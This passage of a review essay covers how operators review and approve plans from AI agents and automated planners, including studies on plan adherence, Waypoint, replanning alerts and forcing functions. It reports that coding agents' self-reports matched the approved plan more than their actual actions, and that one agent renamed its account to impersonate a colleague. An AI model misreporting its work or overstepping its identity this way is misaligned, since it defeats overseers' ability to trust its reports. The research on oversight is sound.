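These figures may make the agents look more erratic than they are, because a single missed step counts as a failure. If an agent carries out each step as planned 85% of the time, its chance of completing all n steps is 0.85 to the power n, which is 61% for three steps, 44% for five and 17% for eleven. Most of the drop in completion rates for longer plans could therefore come from a steady, moderate rate of small departures. Operators need to know which steps the agent skips, because skipping a second look at the map may be harmless, but skipping the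 battery swap is not.

The researchers also tried software that forced the agent to work in the way it had declared. This raised the success rate from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified. However, the software changed more than whether the agent stuck to its plan. The method that did best on ALFWorld carried out several candidate plans separately and kept the most promising attempt, which is possible in a simulation but not with a real drone and a single parcel.

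Agents can follow a plan closely over a short stretch. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) gave agents customer service and other office tasks in which they could look up two records in either order. Changing which record the plan put first changed how often the agent looked that record up first by about 60 to 99 percentage points. Without a plan, some agents mostly chose whichever account record was listed first, and reversing the list reversed their choice. An operator who approves a plan that leaves the order open therefore lacks the assurance that a specified order can give, because the agent's choice may depend on how the records happen to be listed.

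Following the plan's priority did not reliably lead to success, so controlling an agent's next action does not guarantee control over the result. Over complete tasks, success rates ranged from 19.4 percentage points lower to 8.3 points higher with a plan than without one, depending on the model, the plan and the type of task. Most of these differences could be due to chance.

Agents also depart from their plans in everyday use. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared stated plans with recorded actions in 2,646 real coding sessions and found that agents abandoned an average of 28% of their planned steps. This estimate is rough, partly because the program that extracted the plans got about one step in five wrong. The comparison also used only six broad types of action, so any edit to a file could count as a planned edit. In addition, many of the "plans" were remarks the agent made as it worked,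 which no developer had approved.

Developers were no more likely to later change or remove the agent's code after sessions in which the agent strayed further from its plan (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.74 to 1.35). Many departures may have been sensible responses to what the agent found in the code. But this measure captures only problems that developers noticed and corrected, and the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment suggest that developers can miss many.

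A plan can also leave room for bad choices. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy it and start a server. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. An operator who had approved the plan "ask Alex, copy the code, start the server" would have had no warning of this.

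The researchers also had a language model examine 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The first error typically came 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the agents had received evidence of the error before the failure, and in most of those runs no agent acted on it. In 56 runs, the fault was in a plan or policy, so restarting the agent from an earlier saved state would have repeated it. These are a language model's judgements about runs that had already failed, so they can't show how often plans fail or how many of the faults a person could have found before approving the plan.

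An agent's own report on its finished work is a poor way to find out whether it followed the plan. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions, the reports matched the agents' actions fairly well when the agents had kept to their plans. The further an agent strayed, the more its report resembled the original plan instead of what it had done (a rank correlation of 0.55). A developer who compares the report with the approved plan could therefore find that they match even when the agent did something else. To see the difference, they would need the log of actions, which the software, not the agent, records automatically.

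## Does letting operators change the level of detail help?

An overview leaves out the facts that reveal many flaws, but operators often don't read a full log. A common compromise is progressive disclosure, in which the display shows a short version first and operators can open more detail when they want it. *Towards A Robot Explanation System* (2019) argues for this in robots, where a user could get a quick explanation of an action and then ask for more.

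"Changing the level of detail" can mean several things. The delivery drone's operator might control:

- how deep to open the plan, from three flights down to every climb and turn
- which part to open, such as only the flight home
- how often the planner presents a new plan, such as every minute or only when the wind changes
- how local a correction is, from changing one step to asking for a whole new plan

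Researchers have tested these controls in separate experiments, with mixed results. None of the experiments measured whether operators made fewer wrong approvals.

### Choosing the levels

Suppose the drone's display has two levels, the overview and the 60-line log, and the log gives the battery use for each leg but no total. Opening the log shows the operator each leg separately, but the operator can find the battery flaw only by adding up the figures. Switching between the two levels therefore helps little unless one of them shows the running total.

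Opening one part of the plan doesn't help either. The flight home uses 40 units, which looks fine for a drone with a 100-unit battery. For other flaws, however, one line is enough:

| What the operator opens | Battery flaw | Parcel released at 20 metres instead of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Overview | Hidden | Hidden |
| Every line of the flight home | Hidden | Hidden |
| Running battery total | Visible as −10 | Hidden |
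| Full log | Three figures to find and add | Visible on one line |

No single level of detail makes both flaws easy to see, which is a good reason to let operators switch between levels. But a designer has to choose the levels by the flaws they reveal, since three versions of the same log at different lengths could all leave out the total.

### How developers skim plans

*Waypoint* provides the most direct evidence on progressive disclosure for machine-written plans. Felder, Cena and Chen interviewed developers, built a tool for reviewing plans and then tested it.

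The researchers interviewed 10 software practitioners, nine of whom worked at large companies. Six described skimming plans, limiting their reading time or simply approving them. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but checked the resulting code line by line. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the result or expected to inspect it later. One of these five said reading a skipped section would have saved 30 minutes during deployment.

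More detail would not have exposed every flaw. One practitioner described a plan that could not work because of a network restriction recorded deep in another team's wiki. The agent had overlooked the restriction, so opening the rest of the plan would probably not have revealed it.

### What Waypoint shows and what it folds away

The tool, also called Waypoint, instructs a coding agent to write its plan in a set format. Four kinds of information stay in view:

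- the scope of the work, including which sources the agent inspected and which it could not reach
- its assumptions, each marked as seen in the code, taken from a named outside source, due for a later check or unsupported
- its main decisions, with reasons and rejected alternatives
- the checks that each phase must pass, marked as ones the agent can run or ones that need a person

The agent puts the full list of edits, the commands and the code-level detail in sections that are collapsed by default. It needs this material to do the work, but a developer may not need it to judge the plan. Before finishing, the agent rereads the plan once to find unstated assumptions, and again to collapse anything the developer doesn't need.

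Developers can comment on any passage, edit it, add a check or reject an assumption. Any assumption they don't reject counts as accepted. Felder and colleagues chose this rule to avoid a long series of confirmations that people would click through, but it means that assumptions nobody has read also count as accepted.

### The trial with 16 developers

Sixteen developers each planned two features for an unfamiliar bookmark manager: a bin for deleted bookmarks and a way to arrange bookmarks by hand. They used Waypoint for one feature and their agent's ordinary plan mode for the other. Half worked with Claude Code and half with Codex. They revised each plan until they believed the agent could carry it out reliably on its own, then answered a three-question quiz from memory. The researchers later had agents carry out all 32 plans without human help.

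| Measure | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for review and revision | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Rounds of revision, all developers | 21 | 21 |
| Requests for tests, checks or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Corrections to what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| Requests to change how the plan was presented | 12 | 7 |
| Willingness to let the agent proceed (1 to 5) | 3.4 | 3.9 |

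With Waypoint, developers asked for fewer changes to the plan's layout and more changes that could affect the result. Some of the increase may be because review and revision took longer. Across all 16 developers, they took about 288 minutes with Waypoint and 131 with the ordinary mode, including the time agents spent revising. Developers corrected the software's behaviour about once every 19 minutes with both. They requested tests and evidence more often with Waypoint, once every 14 minutes instead of once every 22, but Waypoint's plans list the checks and let developers add their own, which encourages such requests.

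Even with the new format, not everyone engaged with the plans. In seven of the 32 sessions, the developer made no request at all.

The researchers then checked whether agents carried out the requests that had made it into the accepted plans. Agents carried out 31 of 33 with Waypoint and 11 of 18 with the ordinary mode. Six of the seven they missed in the ordinary mode concerned tests, a final check or delivering the work in stages. Felder and colleagues do not treat this as a controlled comparison, because the two sets of requests differed in size and content. Waypoint also instructs the agent to run each check it can and attach the evidence, which could explain the difference even if folding the plan had no effect on how well people reviewed it.

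The finished software doesn't show whether the reviews helped, because every version, including 16 that agents built without a plan, passed all the researchers' tests of the required behaviour. The tests left out so much that one ordinary-mode version passed even though the agent had stopped after the backend work and skipped the planned web and mobile changes.

The Waypoint versions also took longer to build (21.7 minutes on average, compared with 15.0) and cost more ($4.15, compared with $3.29).

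### More willing to approve, but no better on the quiz

Developers trusted Waypoint more than the ordinary mode and were more willing to let the agent carry out its plans. But their quiz scores did not differ significantly between the two, and neither did their ratings of how well they understood what the plan would change and why. When asked to compare the two directly, 15 of the 16 developers said Waypoint gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do.

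This combination has a reassuring explanation and a worrying one. Developers may have been more willing to approve because their requests had improved the plans. Or they may have felt more in control and approved more readily, without becoming any better at recognising a bad plan. The distinction matters because

bad plans carried out = flawed plans × share of flawed plans approved

Suppose that after an ordinary review, 20 plans in 100 still have a flaw and developers approve 60% of those, so agents carry out 12 flawed plans. Then suppose a new tool raises the approval rate for flawed plans to 80%. If the developers' corrections have halved the number of flawed plans, agents carry out 8 of them. If the corrections haven't removed any flaws, agents carry out 16.

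The trial can't show which explanation is right, because the researchers did not plant flaws or record which of the accepted plans had them. The quiz was also a weak test of understanding, because two of its three questions were about the existing software and only one was about the plan. Felder and colleagues argue that developers don't need to understand the whole codebase as long as they can judge a plan's scope, assumptions and evidence. Developers did feel better able to judge the assumptions with Waypoint (3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.1), but the researchers did not test whether they judged them better.

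The trial also compared complete tools. Waypoint changed how the agent wrote the plan, how developers commented on it and how the agent carried it out, so the results can't isolate the effect of folding away the detail.

### Choosing how often new plans appear

When a planner keeps revising its plan, the operator may have to review a new version every minute or less. In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) tested whether letting operators set the pace helps.

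In their simulation, one person directed several uncrewed vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones. When the planner had a schedule it rated better than the current one, a button lit up and a sound played. The operator could then compare the two schedules and accept, reject or try to change the new one. In an earlier experiment, these prompts came at fixed intervals of 30, 45 or 120 seconds, and more frequent prompts led to higher workload and worse performance.

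In the new experiment, 29 people each completed three 15-minute missions, which started with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. This time they could use a dial to set the interval anywhere from 1 to 360 seconds or turn the prompts off.

| Starting interval | People who never changed it (of 29) | Mean interval over the mission | Median interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 12 | 65 seconds | 30 seconds |
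| 45 seconds | 13 | 70 seconds | 45 seconds |
| 120 seconds | 8 | 102 seconds | 93 seconds |

The same people chose different intervals depending on where the dial started. Clare and colleagues call this a framing effect, meaning that the starting value influenced which settings seemed reasonable. Inertia could also explain much of it, since nobody touched the dial in more than a third of the missions.

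The starting interval also affected the results. People found the fewest targets and tracked them for the least time when they started at 30 seconds, and they destroyed the most hostile targets when they started at 45 seconds. It is not clear why. On average, people opened the schedule comparison about equally often regardless of the starting interval, and the intervals they chose did not correlate with their performance. Frequent prompts may have distracted people even when they didn't respond.

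Workload differed between the intervals in the fixed-rate experiment, but not between the three starting intervals when people had the dial. The researchers conclude that people used the dial to manage their workload, though a study of 29 people could miss a modest difference in workload. The dial did not improve performance overall.

There may be no single best replanning rate. In *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Maere, Clare and Cummings report that more replanning led the vehicles to destroy more targets but track them less well. Designers who let operators adjust the rate still have to choose the default carefully, because many operators will leave it unchanged.

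These experiments measured how well the missions went, not whether operators accepted bad schedules. Fewer prompts might give the operator more time to check each plan, but could also leave a drone following an outdated plan for longer.

### Correcting one step or the whole plan

An operator who finds a flaw can ask the planner to rewrite the whole plan or only the steps involved. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared these options for plans that divide a question among several language-model agents. One agent might search for the birthplaces of two basketball players, and another might calculate the distance between those places. The display shows the plan as a graph, with arrows for the information passed between steps.

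Thirteen people at an industry research lab each worked on eight questions. For each question, they received a plan that could contain errors, revised it and ran it to get an answer. For four questions, they used a basic version of the software that let them edit the graph by hand or send the planner a message about the whole plan. For the other four, they used a fuller version that also let them select part of the plan for rewriting, or merge and split steps automatically.

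The fuller version didn't improve accuracy. People answered about 33 of 52 questions correctly with it and 37 of 52 with the basic version, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They reported less mental effort when editing the graph with the fuller version (3.9 out of 7, compared with 4.4), but made more edits.

They also checked less as the session went on. Early on, many checked the results of individual steps, but later they tended to accept answers that looked plausible. He, Kim and colleagues attribute this to fatigue. Their evidence comes from observing the sessions, not from counting checks.

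They then tested the planner without people. They took 200 correct plans, damaged them in known ways to produce 1,150 broken ones, and gave a language model instructions for undoing the damage. The table shows how often the repaired plans for mathematics problems gave the right answer. It leaves out repairs that did not fit back into the rest of the plan.

| Repair needed | Model rewrote the whole plan | Model saw and rewrote only the selected steps | Model saw the whole plan but rewrote only the selected steps |
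|---|---|---|---|
| Change a step's description | 86% | 90% | 88% |
| Give a step to a different agent | 86% | 80% | 72% |
| Merge consecutive steps | 86% | 86% | 90% |
| Add a missing step | 86% | 13% | 38% |
| Merge parallel steps | 76% | 2% | 40% |

Local repairs worked about as well as full rewrites when the problem was within a single step, but much worse when the repair affected how steps connected. For the drone, changing the release height from 20 metres to 2 affects only one step, while adding a battery swap between the deliveries requires a flight home and changes every later arrival time.

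A local repair has the advantage of leaving the rest of the plan alone. One participant compared asking for a complete rewrite to "rolling a dice". In the benchmark, steps outside the selection never changed when the model rewrote only the selected steps. When it rewrote the whole plan, up to 2.7% of the other steps changed on average, depending on the type of repair. In a 60-line flight log, that would be one or two lines. An operator who had already checked the log would have to find the changed lines and check them again.

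An operator has to notice that the battery swap is missing before choosing how to ask for it. The benchmark gave the model the correct repair, so it did not test this first step, which is the hardest part of plan review.

### Fitting an explanation to the operator's expertise

Some researchers want software to choose the level of detail instead of the operator. *HEXAR* (2026) describes a system for robots in which a selector decides which modules should answer a user's question. A question about the robot's overall task might go to the planning module, and a question about a detour might go to the navigation module.

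*Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) presents a mathematical method for choosing what to explain. The method extends model reconciliation, in which the planner explains a plan by correcting the user's model of the problem. In this method, the user's model is a simplified version of the planner's, with some facts missing.

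The operator starts by suggesting an alternative to the plan. In one example, a Mars rover plans to return to its lander and recharge before it samples a rock, and the operator asks why it doesn't go straight to the rock. The planner's full model includes several battery thresholds and the state of the rover's storage, but the operator only needs to know that sampling requires a battery level above 75%.

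In general, if F is the set of alternatives the user has suggested, an explanation E is a set of missing facts such that

every plan π in F fails in the model M_H + E

where M_H is the user's model. The software looks for the E that requires the fewest changes to that model. It doesn't know exactly what the user knows, so it looks for an explanation that would work for the least informed person who could have suggested those alternatives. The same explanation will also work for anyone who knows more.

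Sreedharan and colleagues tested the method on five standard sets of planning problems. In the rover problems, ruling out one alternative took an average of 3.6 changes to the user's model, compared with 169 for explaining every missing fact. The reduction was proportionally smaller in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, from 221 changes to 51. With four alternatives to rule out, the exact search took over three minutes on the rover problems, while an approximate method took 49 seconds and gave only slightly longer explanations.

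The level of detail in the answer depends on the level of detail in the question. In a demonstration, a robot put away groceries but relied on a person to put a jar of sugar on a high shelf. A novice who asked why the robot didn't do this itself would learn that it could not reach. An expert who suggested a particular grip would learn that it was too low on the jar and would make the arm hit the table.

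The tests involved no users, so they can't show whether people understand these explanations or make better decisions with them. The method also assumes that the user's model is incomplete but not wrong, and that the planner's model is correct.

Its most serious limitation for plan review is that the software explains nothing until the user suggests an alternative. The drone operator who expected to fly to A, B and home has no alternative in mind when the planner proposes exactly that, so the operator never learns about the battery.

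### Trading understanding against workload

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, suggest choosing the level of detail with a formula. The information bottleneck is a method from information theory for compressing a description while keeping what matters for some purpose. It chooses the groups Z that maximise

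I(Y;Z) − β I(X;Z)

X is the full detail and Y is what the person needs to predict. I(Y;Z) is how many bits of information the groups retain about Y. I(X;Z) is how many they retain about the full detail, which the researchers call complexity. The number β sets how heavily complexity counts against a display, so a higher β produces fewer, broader groups.

Suppose the drone's map has eight equally likely squares. The planner rates four as good to fly over and four as bad, with two of each in the east and two of each in the west. The operator needs to know which squares are good.

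| Map | Complexity, I(X;Z) | Useful information, I(Y;Z) | Score with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight separate squares | 3 bits | 1 bit | −0.5 |
| Two zones, good and bad | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| Two zones, east and west | 1 bit | 0 bits | −0.5 |
| One zone | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |

The map of good and bad zones works best because it keeps all the useful information and nothing else. The map of east and west is just as simple but contains none of that information.

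The researchers tested whether these quantities correspond to what people experience. Participants saw a map that divided a grid or a set of colours into one to eight regions, each with a value. They ranked features by value, chose the best path through a grid and rated their workload. The researchers included maps with irrelevant groupings, like the east and west zones, to vary complexity and usefulness separately. They measured distortion, the opposite of usefulness, as the average squared error when someone predicts the true values from the map.

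The table gives rank correlations, with 45 people in each experiment after exclusions.

| Task | Distortion and ranking score | Distortion and path score | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with random values | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Grid with values falling away from one square | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Colours with smoothly changing values | −0.47 | not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
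| Colours with values that jump | −0.40 | not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

People understood less when the map distorted the values more. The link between complexity and workload was weaker. It was significant for only one of the four tasks when they were analyzed separately, but it was significant in both experiments when the researchers combined the tasks and accounted for differences between people.

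Some of the strongest correlations are unsurprising, because people can't tell which of two squares is better from a map that merges them, and this lowers their ranking scores. The path results are more informative because people had to use what they had learned. Distortion predicted path scores on the grids, where the map covered the same squares as the path, but not for the colours, where people had to translate from a separate chart. Sanneman and colleagues suggest that this extra step, along with lucky guesses, hid any effect.

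The experiments asked people to understand what a planner values, but not to approve a plan. The method also needs the true values, so a map based on a planner's mistaken values would mislead people however well it was compressed. Because distortion is an average, a map can score well overall while hiding the one square where the drone must not fly. A designer could prevent this by giving that square an extremely bad value, but only after recognising the danger.

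Other evidence suggests that trimming an explanation has modest benefits. In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (2026), a study of 99 people, removing or grouping irrelevant details affected how quickly people answered questions, but not how confident they were. The effect on accuracy was barely significant (p = 0.049). *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) compared complete explanations of an agent's behaviour with ones that described only how it differed from behaviour the user already knew. The results did not differ significantly, even when the second kind was much shorter.

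### What if nobody opens the detail?

The main objection to progressive disclosure is that operators open the detail when they suspect a problem, and they have no reason to suspect one if the overview hides the flaw. The drone's overview is the same for the sound flight and the flawed one, so operators will open the detail equally often for both unless something else makes them suspicious. Felder and colleagues acknowledge the risk, calling selective review "a design target with a failure mode of its own".

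One reply is that operators don't read all the detail when it is in full view either. The comparison depends on

share of flaws caught = share of plans opened × share of flaws found once opened

Suppose operators open the running battery total for 30% of plans and always notice a negative figure. They will catch 30% of the battery flaws, compared with about 3% for operators who read 20 random lines of the full log. A total that operators have to open can therefore be much better than a long log, but one that is always in view would be better than either, and it takes up only one line. Designers should hide detail only if it is unlikely to reveal a serious flaw.

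Waypoint follows a similar principle by keeping assumptions and decisions in view, but it relies on the agent to recognise its own assumptions. If the drone's planner has treated a forecast tailwind as a fact, it may not list the tailwind as an assumption. The agent also chooses which details to collapse, so it could hide one that would lead a person to reject the plan. Even an accurate list may not be enough, since the linked list of requirements and assumptions for Magentic-UI did not help people catch more wrong answers.

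Software can also offer detail without being asked. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) proposes that a robot should explain an action when it is likely to surprise the user. The robot keeps a list of the actions each user would expect next and explains any action that isn't on it. For example, if the robot heads for the dishwasher while putting away a used cup, it might explain that the dishwasher door is closed and needs to be opened.

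Surprise is a good trigger for explaining odd-looking plans, but it can miss bad plans that look ordinary. Most operators would expect "Deliver to A, deliver to B, return", so that plan would not trigger an explanation even if it were bad, whereas a sound plan with an unexpected battery swap would.

A better trigger for plan review would be a sign of risk, such as a battery level that falls below a reserve. He, Kim and colleagues recommend such automatic warnings, for example when a step has no connection to the rest of the plan or its inputs don't match the previous step's outputs. These warnings don't depend on the operator suspecting a problem, but they cover only the flaws the software is programmed to detect.

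## What else helps an operator find a flaw?

An operator can approve a bad plan even after opening every level of detail, because a list of steps rarely shows what would make the plan fail. Designers have tried remedies that don't depend on the level of detail. Some have the display also show limits, reasons or answers to the operator's questions. Others change who plans first, who sets the goals or who does the checking. Researchers have seldom tested any of these remedies by counting how often operators wrongly approve a plan.

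### Showing the limits as well as the steps

A map of the delivery drone's route could include a circle around each stop, showing how far the drone can fly on its remaining charge. At B the drone has 30 units left and needs 40 to get home, so home lies outside B's circle, and the operator can see the flaw without adding anything up.

Displays like this follow a method called ecological interface design. Its two goals, according to Vicente and Rasmussen's *Ecological Interface Design*, are to avoid making people think harder than the task requires and to support every kind of thinking they may need, from practised reactions to solving unfamiliar problems.

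The designer starts by describing the work at five levels, without reference to any particular plan. For the drone, these could be:

- the purpose, which is to deliver both parcels and get home
- the underlying laws, such as that the drone can't use more energy than it stores
- the processes, such as flying and releasing parcels
- the equipment, such as the battery and rotors
- the position and condition of each object

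An operator can move down a level to see how something happens, or up a level to see why it matters. An ordinary list of steps covers only the processes, so it doesn't show the underlying law that the battery flaw breaks. An ecological display has to show both the processes and the laws, and connect them.

An air traffic control experiment tested whether stronger connections help people catch faulty automated advice. The 16 participants were students and staff at an aerospace faculty, not professional controllers. When they selected an aircraft, a diagram showed which headings and speeds would bring it too close to another one. The automation occasionally advised a new heading or speed, which took effect after 30 seconds unless the participant rejected it.

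In half of the test scenarios, one aircraft broadcast a position 7.5 nautical miles behind its true one. The diagram used the broadcast position, while the main screen showed the radar position, so the aircraft and its danger zone did not line up. In each of these scenarios, the error made three of the four pieces of advice wrong.

All participants had the diagram, but eight could also click on a danger zone to highlight the aircraft causing it, or point at an aircraft to highlight its zone. In the more complex traffic, this group identified the faulty aircraft and explained the error significantly more often (p = 0.046). But they did not reject significantly more of the wrong advice, and both groups accepted much of it.

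Participants could steer an aircraft by hand only after the automation had given advice about it, so many accepted the advice, regardless of its quality, just to clear it and take over. When operators can immediately override what they approve, wrong approvals are a poor measure of which faults they have noticed.

The experiment can't show whether the diagram is better than an ordinary radar screen, because every participant had the diagram. In earlier process control experiments, ecological displays helped people diagnose faults. But people may need training to use these displays well. Only three of the eight participants discovered the quickest way to use the highlighting, and two of those three rejected most of the wrong advice.

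A display of limits also shows every other workable option, so operators may reject a sound plan because they can see one they prefer. The display can also mislead operators if its data are wrong. They could see the position error because the screen combined two independent sources. If the drone's planner wrongly records that the battery holds 120 units, and the software draws the circle from that figure, home will appear to be within reach. A second circle based on the battery's own charge sensor would reveal the discrepancy.

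### Giving the reason for a critical step

Reasons helped operators reject bad detours in the first RoboLeader convoy experiment, but a study of emergency descents had a less encouraging result. Pilots under time pressure had to judge automatically generated plans, some accurate and some not, for landing a damaged or malfunctioning aircraft on a runway. They saw each plan as a flight path and as a list of actions. Some versions of the list explained why critical actions were needed, emphasised which actions had to happen in a particular order, or did both.

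The pilots were little better than chance at telling which plans were accurate. The extra information did improve some aspects of their reasoning about the plans, which is useful if a pilot later has to adapt one.

The two tasks probably differed in what people could check. Convoy operators could compare "dense fog" with a message saying the fog had cleared. A pilot who reads that a turn is needed to lose height still can't easily work out whether the turn will lose enough.

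This suggests giving reasons that include the facts needed to check them. Suppose the drone's planner proposes two trips with a battery swap between them. It could explain the swap in either of two ways:

- "Swap the battery to restore the charge."
- "Swap the battery, because 30 units will be left and the trip to B and back needs 80."

The first explanation would sound right even if the swap came at the wrong point in the plan. The second contains two numbers that the operator can compare with each other and with the battery gauge.

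Such reasons mean extra work for the designer, because the planner has to record why it chose each critical step as it builds the plan. A language model asked for a reason afterwards can give a plausible one that had nothing to do with the choice.

### Asking "why this and not that?"

Operators often want to know why the planner rejected the plan they had in mind. An answer that compares the two is called a contrastive explanation. One way to produce it is to turn the operator's question into a condition, have the planner find the best plan that meets the condition, and report the difference:

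extra cost = cost of the best plan that meets the condition − cost of the proposed plan

Suppose the planner's model lists the battery's capacity as 120 units, and the planner proposes flying to A, B and home in one trip. The operator asks, "Why not make two trips, with a battery swap between them?" The planner adds the condition "swap the battery after A" and finds a plan that uses 150 units, 40 more than the single trip's 110.

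Whether this helps depends on the question and on how the software words the answer:

| Operator's question | Possible answer | Reveals the battery flaw? |
|---|---|---|
| Why not make two trips? | Two trips use 150 units, and one trip uses 110 | Yes, if the operator knows that the battery holds 100 |
| Why not make two trips? | Two trips take 20 minutes longer | No |
| Why not visit B first? | The customer at A leaves at noon | No |

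All three answers could be true, and all three give reasons for the flawed plan. The first exposes the flaw only because it mentions the quantity that makes the plan fail. Designers can make operators more likely to notice a flaw by including every limited resource in each answer, whatever the operator asked.

There is little evidence that such answers lead to better decisions. The reinforcement-learning study described earlier found no significant advantage for contrastive explanations, and it did not involve approving plans. The operator also needs to have an alternative in mind before asking.

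A simpler tool lets the operator try the alternative and see the result. *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, by Clare, Cummings and colleagues, describes a simulation of uncrewed vehicles in which people could drag a task the planner had left out into its proposed schedule. The planner then recalculated, and the screen compared the current, proposed and revised schedules by the area they would search and the share of high, medium and low priority tasks they included.

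Everyone in the experiment had this tool, so its effect is unknown. It showed what a change would do, but not why the planner's own plan was different. One participant still couldn't understand why the planner left tasks unassigned while some vehicles seemed to be idle.

### Letting the operator set the planner's goals

Some plans are bad because the planner optimizes for the wrong goal. Clare and colleagues tested whether operators do better when they can change the goals during a mission. Their planner could prioritize five things: covering new ground, carrying out the operator's search requests, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. Thirty people, in three groups, each flew two 20-minute missions. One group had fixed goals, another could choose one priority at a time, and the third could choose any combination.

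People who could combine priorities did better than those with fixed goals on one measure of awareness, correctly reclassifying unknown targets from intelligence reports (p = 0.003). Their advantage in answering questions about the mission fell just short of significance (p = 0.057). They also rated their own performance and confidence higher than either of the other groups did, but overall mission performance did not differ significantly between the groups.

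Choosing a single priority had clearer effects, both good and bad. In one mission, the rules changed every five minutes. The single-priority group found more targets in the first five minutes, when finding targets was the main aim. But three of its members destroyed a hostile target while the rules forbade it, and nobody in the other two groups did. This may be chance, since three such people randomly assigned to three groups of ten would all land in the same group about 9% of the time. It is also plausible that people who could select only one priority tended to overlook the other rules. They changed the setting an average of 28 times per mission, compared with 12 times for people who could combine priorities.

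The control prevents flaws more than it reveals them. An operator who can set the drone's planner to keep a reserve will get fewer plans that run out of power, if the designer included that option. But an operator who switches the reserve off to save time, then forgets, has created a flaw that the planner will treat as an instruction. The experiment did not count how many bad schedules people accepted, so it can't show whether the control prevents more flaws than it creates.

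Operators may also like having control over the goals for reasons unrelated to results. In an earlier study described by Clare and colleagues, six participants gave their highest ratings to the version that offered the most control over the goals. But they made their best plans, judged by the two criteria in their instructions (mission time and the value of the targets), with a version that offered no such control. They had also considered risk, which neither criterion measured, so their plans may have been better by their own standards.

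### Deciding first, with the machine as critic

A machine's early suggestion can shape how the operator sees the problem. One remedy is for the operator to propose a plan first and for software called a critiquing system to criticise it. The system takes a description of the problem and the operator's partial or finished plan, and returns a list of objections. It can be useful even if it contains too little knowledge to make a plan itself. For example, software that modelled only battery use could still flag the drone's single trip.

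A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick decision and makes people think before they accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them with 199 online participants. Each participant looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggestions. Depending on the forcing function, people had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

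The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| Measure | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced reliance on wrong advice, but people still did much worse on those questions than people with no AI. It also did not significantly change overall accuracy. Judging from the averages, accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% with a plain explanation to about 67% with forcing. If following the AI counts as approval, d′ rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.5 and c fell from 0.5 to 0.2. People became somewhat better at telling good advice from bad and less willing to accept either kind. This is worthwhile when a wrong approval does much more harm than a wrong rejection,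 as it does for a drone over a city.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that worked best, but the evidence for this is mixed. People found the forcing versions significantly more complex. They rated them only slightly lower for trust and willingness to use the system, and those differences could be due to chance. However, across participants, the more people liked or trusted a version, the worse they did when the AI was wrong.

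The benefits were also uneven. Among people who enjoy demanding mental work, the share who chose both the right ingredient to remove and the right replacement when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that was not statistically significant. Both groups improved by similar amounts at choosing the ingredient to remove.

An operator can choose an ingredient in seconds but may not have time to make a whole plan. In *Techniques For Improving Pilot Recovery From System Failures*, Pritchett (2001) had airline pilots replan flights after simulated emergencies. An aid that only checked the pilots' own plans significantly worsened their performance and increased their workload. Pritchett concluded that a practical aid has to suggest safe flight paths itself.

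Software that both checks a plan and suggests steps seems to work well when there is less time pressure. *RADAR* (Grover, Sengupta and colleagues, 2020) describes software that helps people build their own plans, and tests a version for students choosing the courses for a degree. People who had both kinds of support planned faster and were more satisfied than experienced planners who had none.

Operators may get some of the benefit of making a plan without making a complete one. *Fault management in supervisory control* reports an experiment in which 30 maritime students diagnosed disturbances with one of two support tools. With one tool, students had to enter the symptoms before they received advice, while the other gave them the correct action directly. Both tools gave the same advice, but students took more incorrect actions with the one that gave it directly. Entering the symptoms may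 have made students look at the system.

For plan review, the equivalent would be a small question with a definite answer. Before the drone's operator sees the plan's battery figures, the software could ask how much charge the drone should have when it lands. An operator who enters 15 and then sees −10 has a reason to stop. Answering takes a few seconds, but operators who do it hundreds of times may start typing the same number without thinking.

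### Having separate software check the plan

Some checks don't need a person. A plan validator works through a plan step by step, using a formal description of each action. At each step, it checks that the conditions for the action hold, then applies the action's effects. It would find that the drone's battery runs out on the flight home and reject the plan every time.

A validator can reliably check only the rules that somebody has written down. If nobody has entered the closed airspace over the stadium, the validator will approve a flight through it. It will also miss mistakes in any data it shares with the planner, so it is most useful when its data comes from a separate source.

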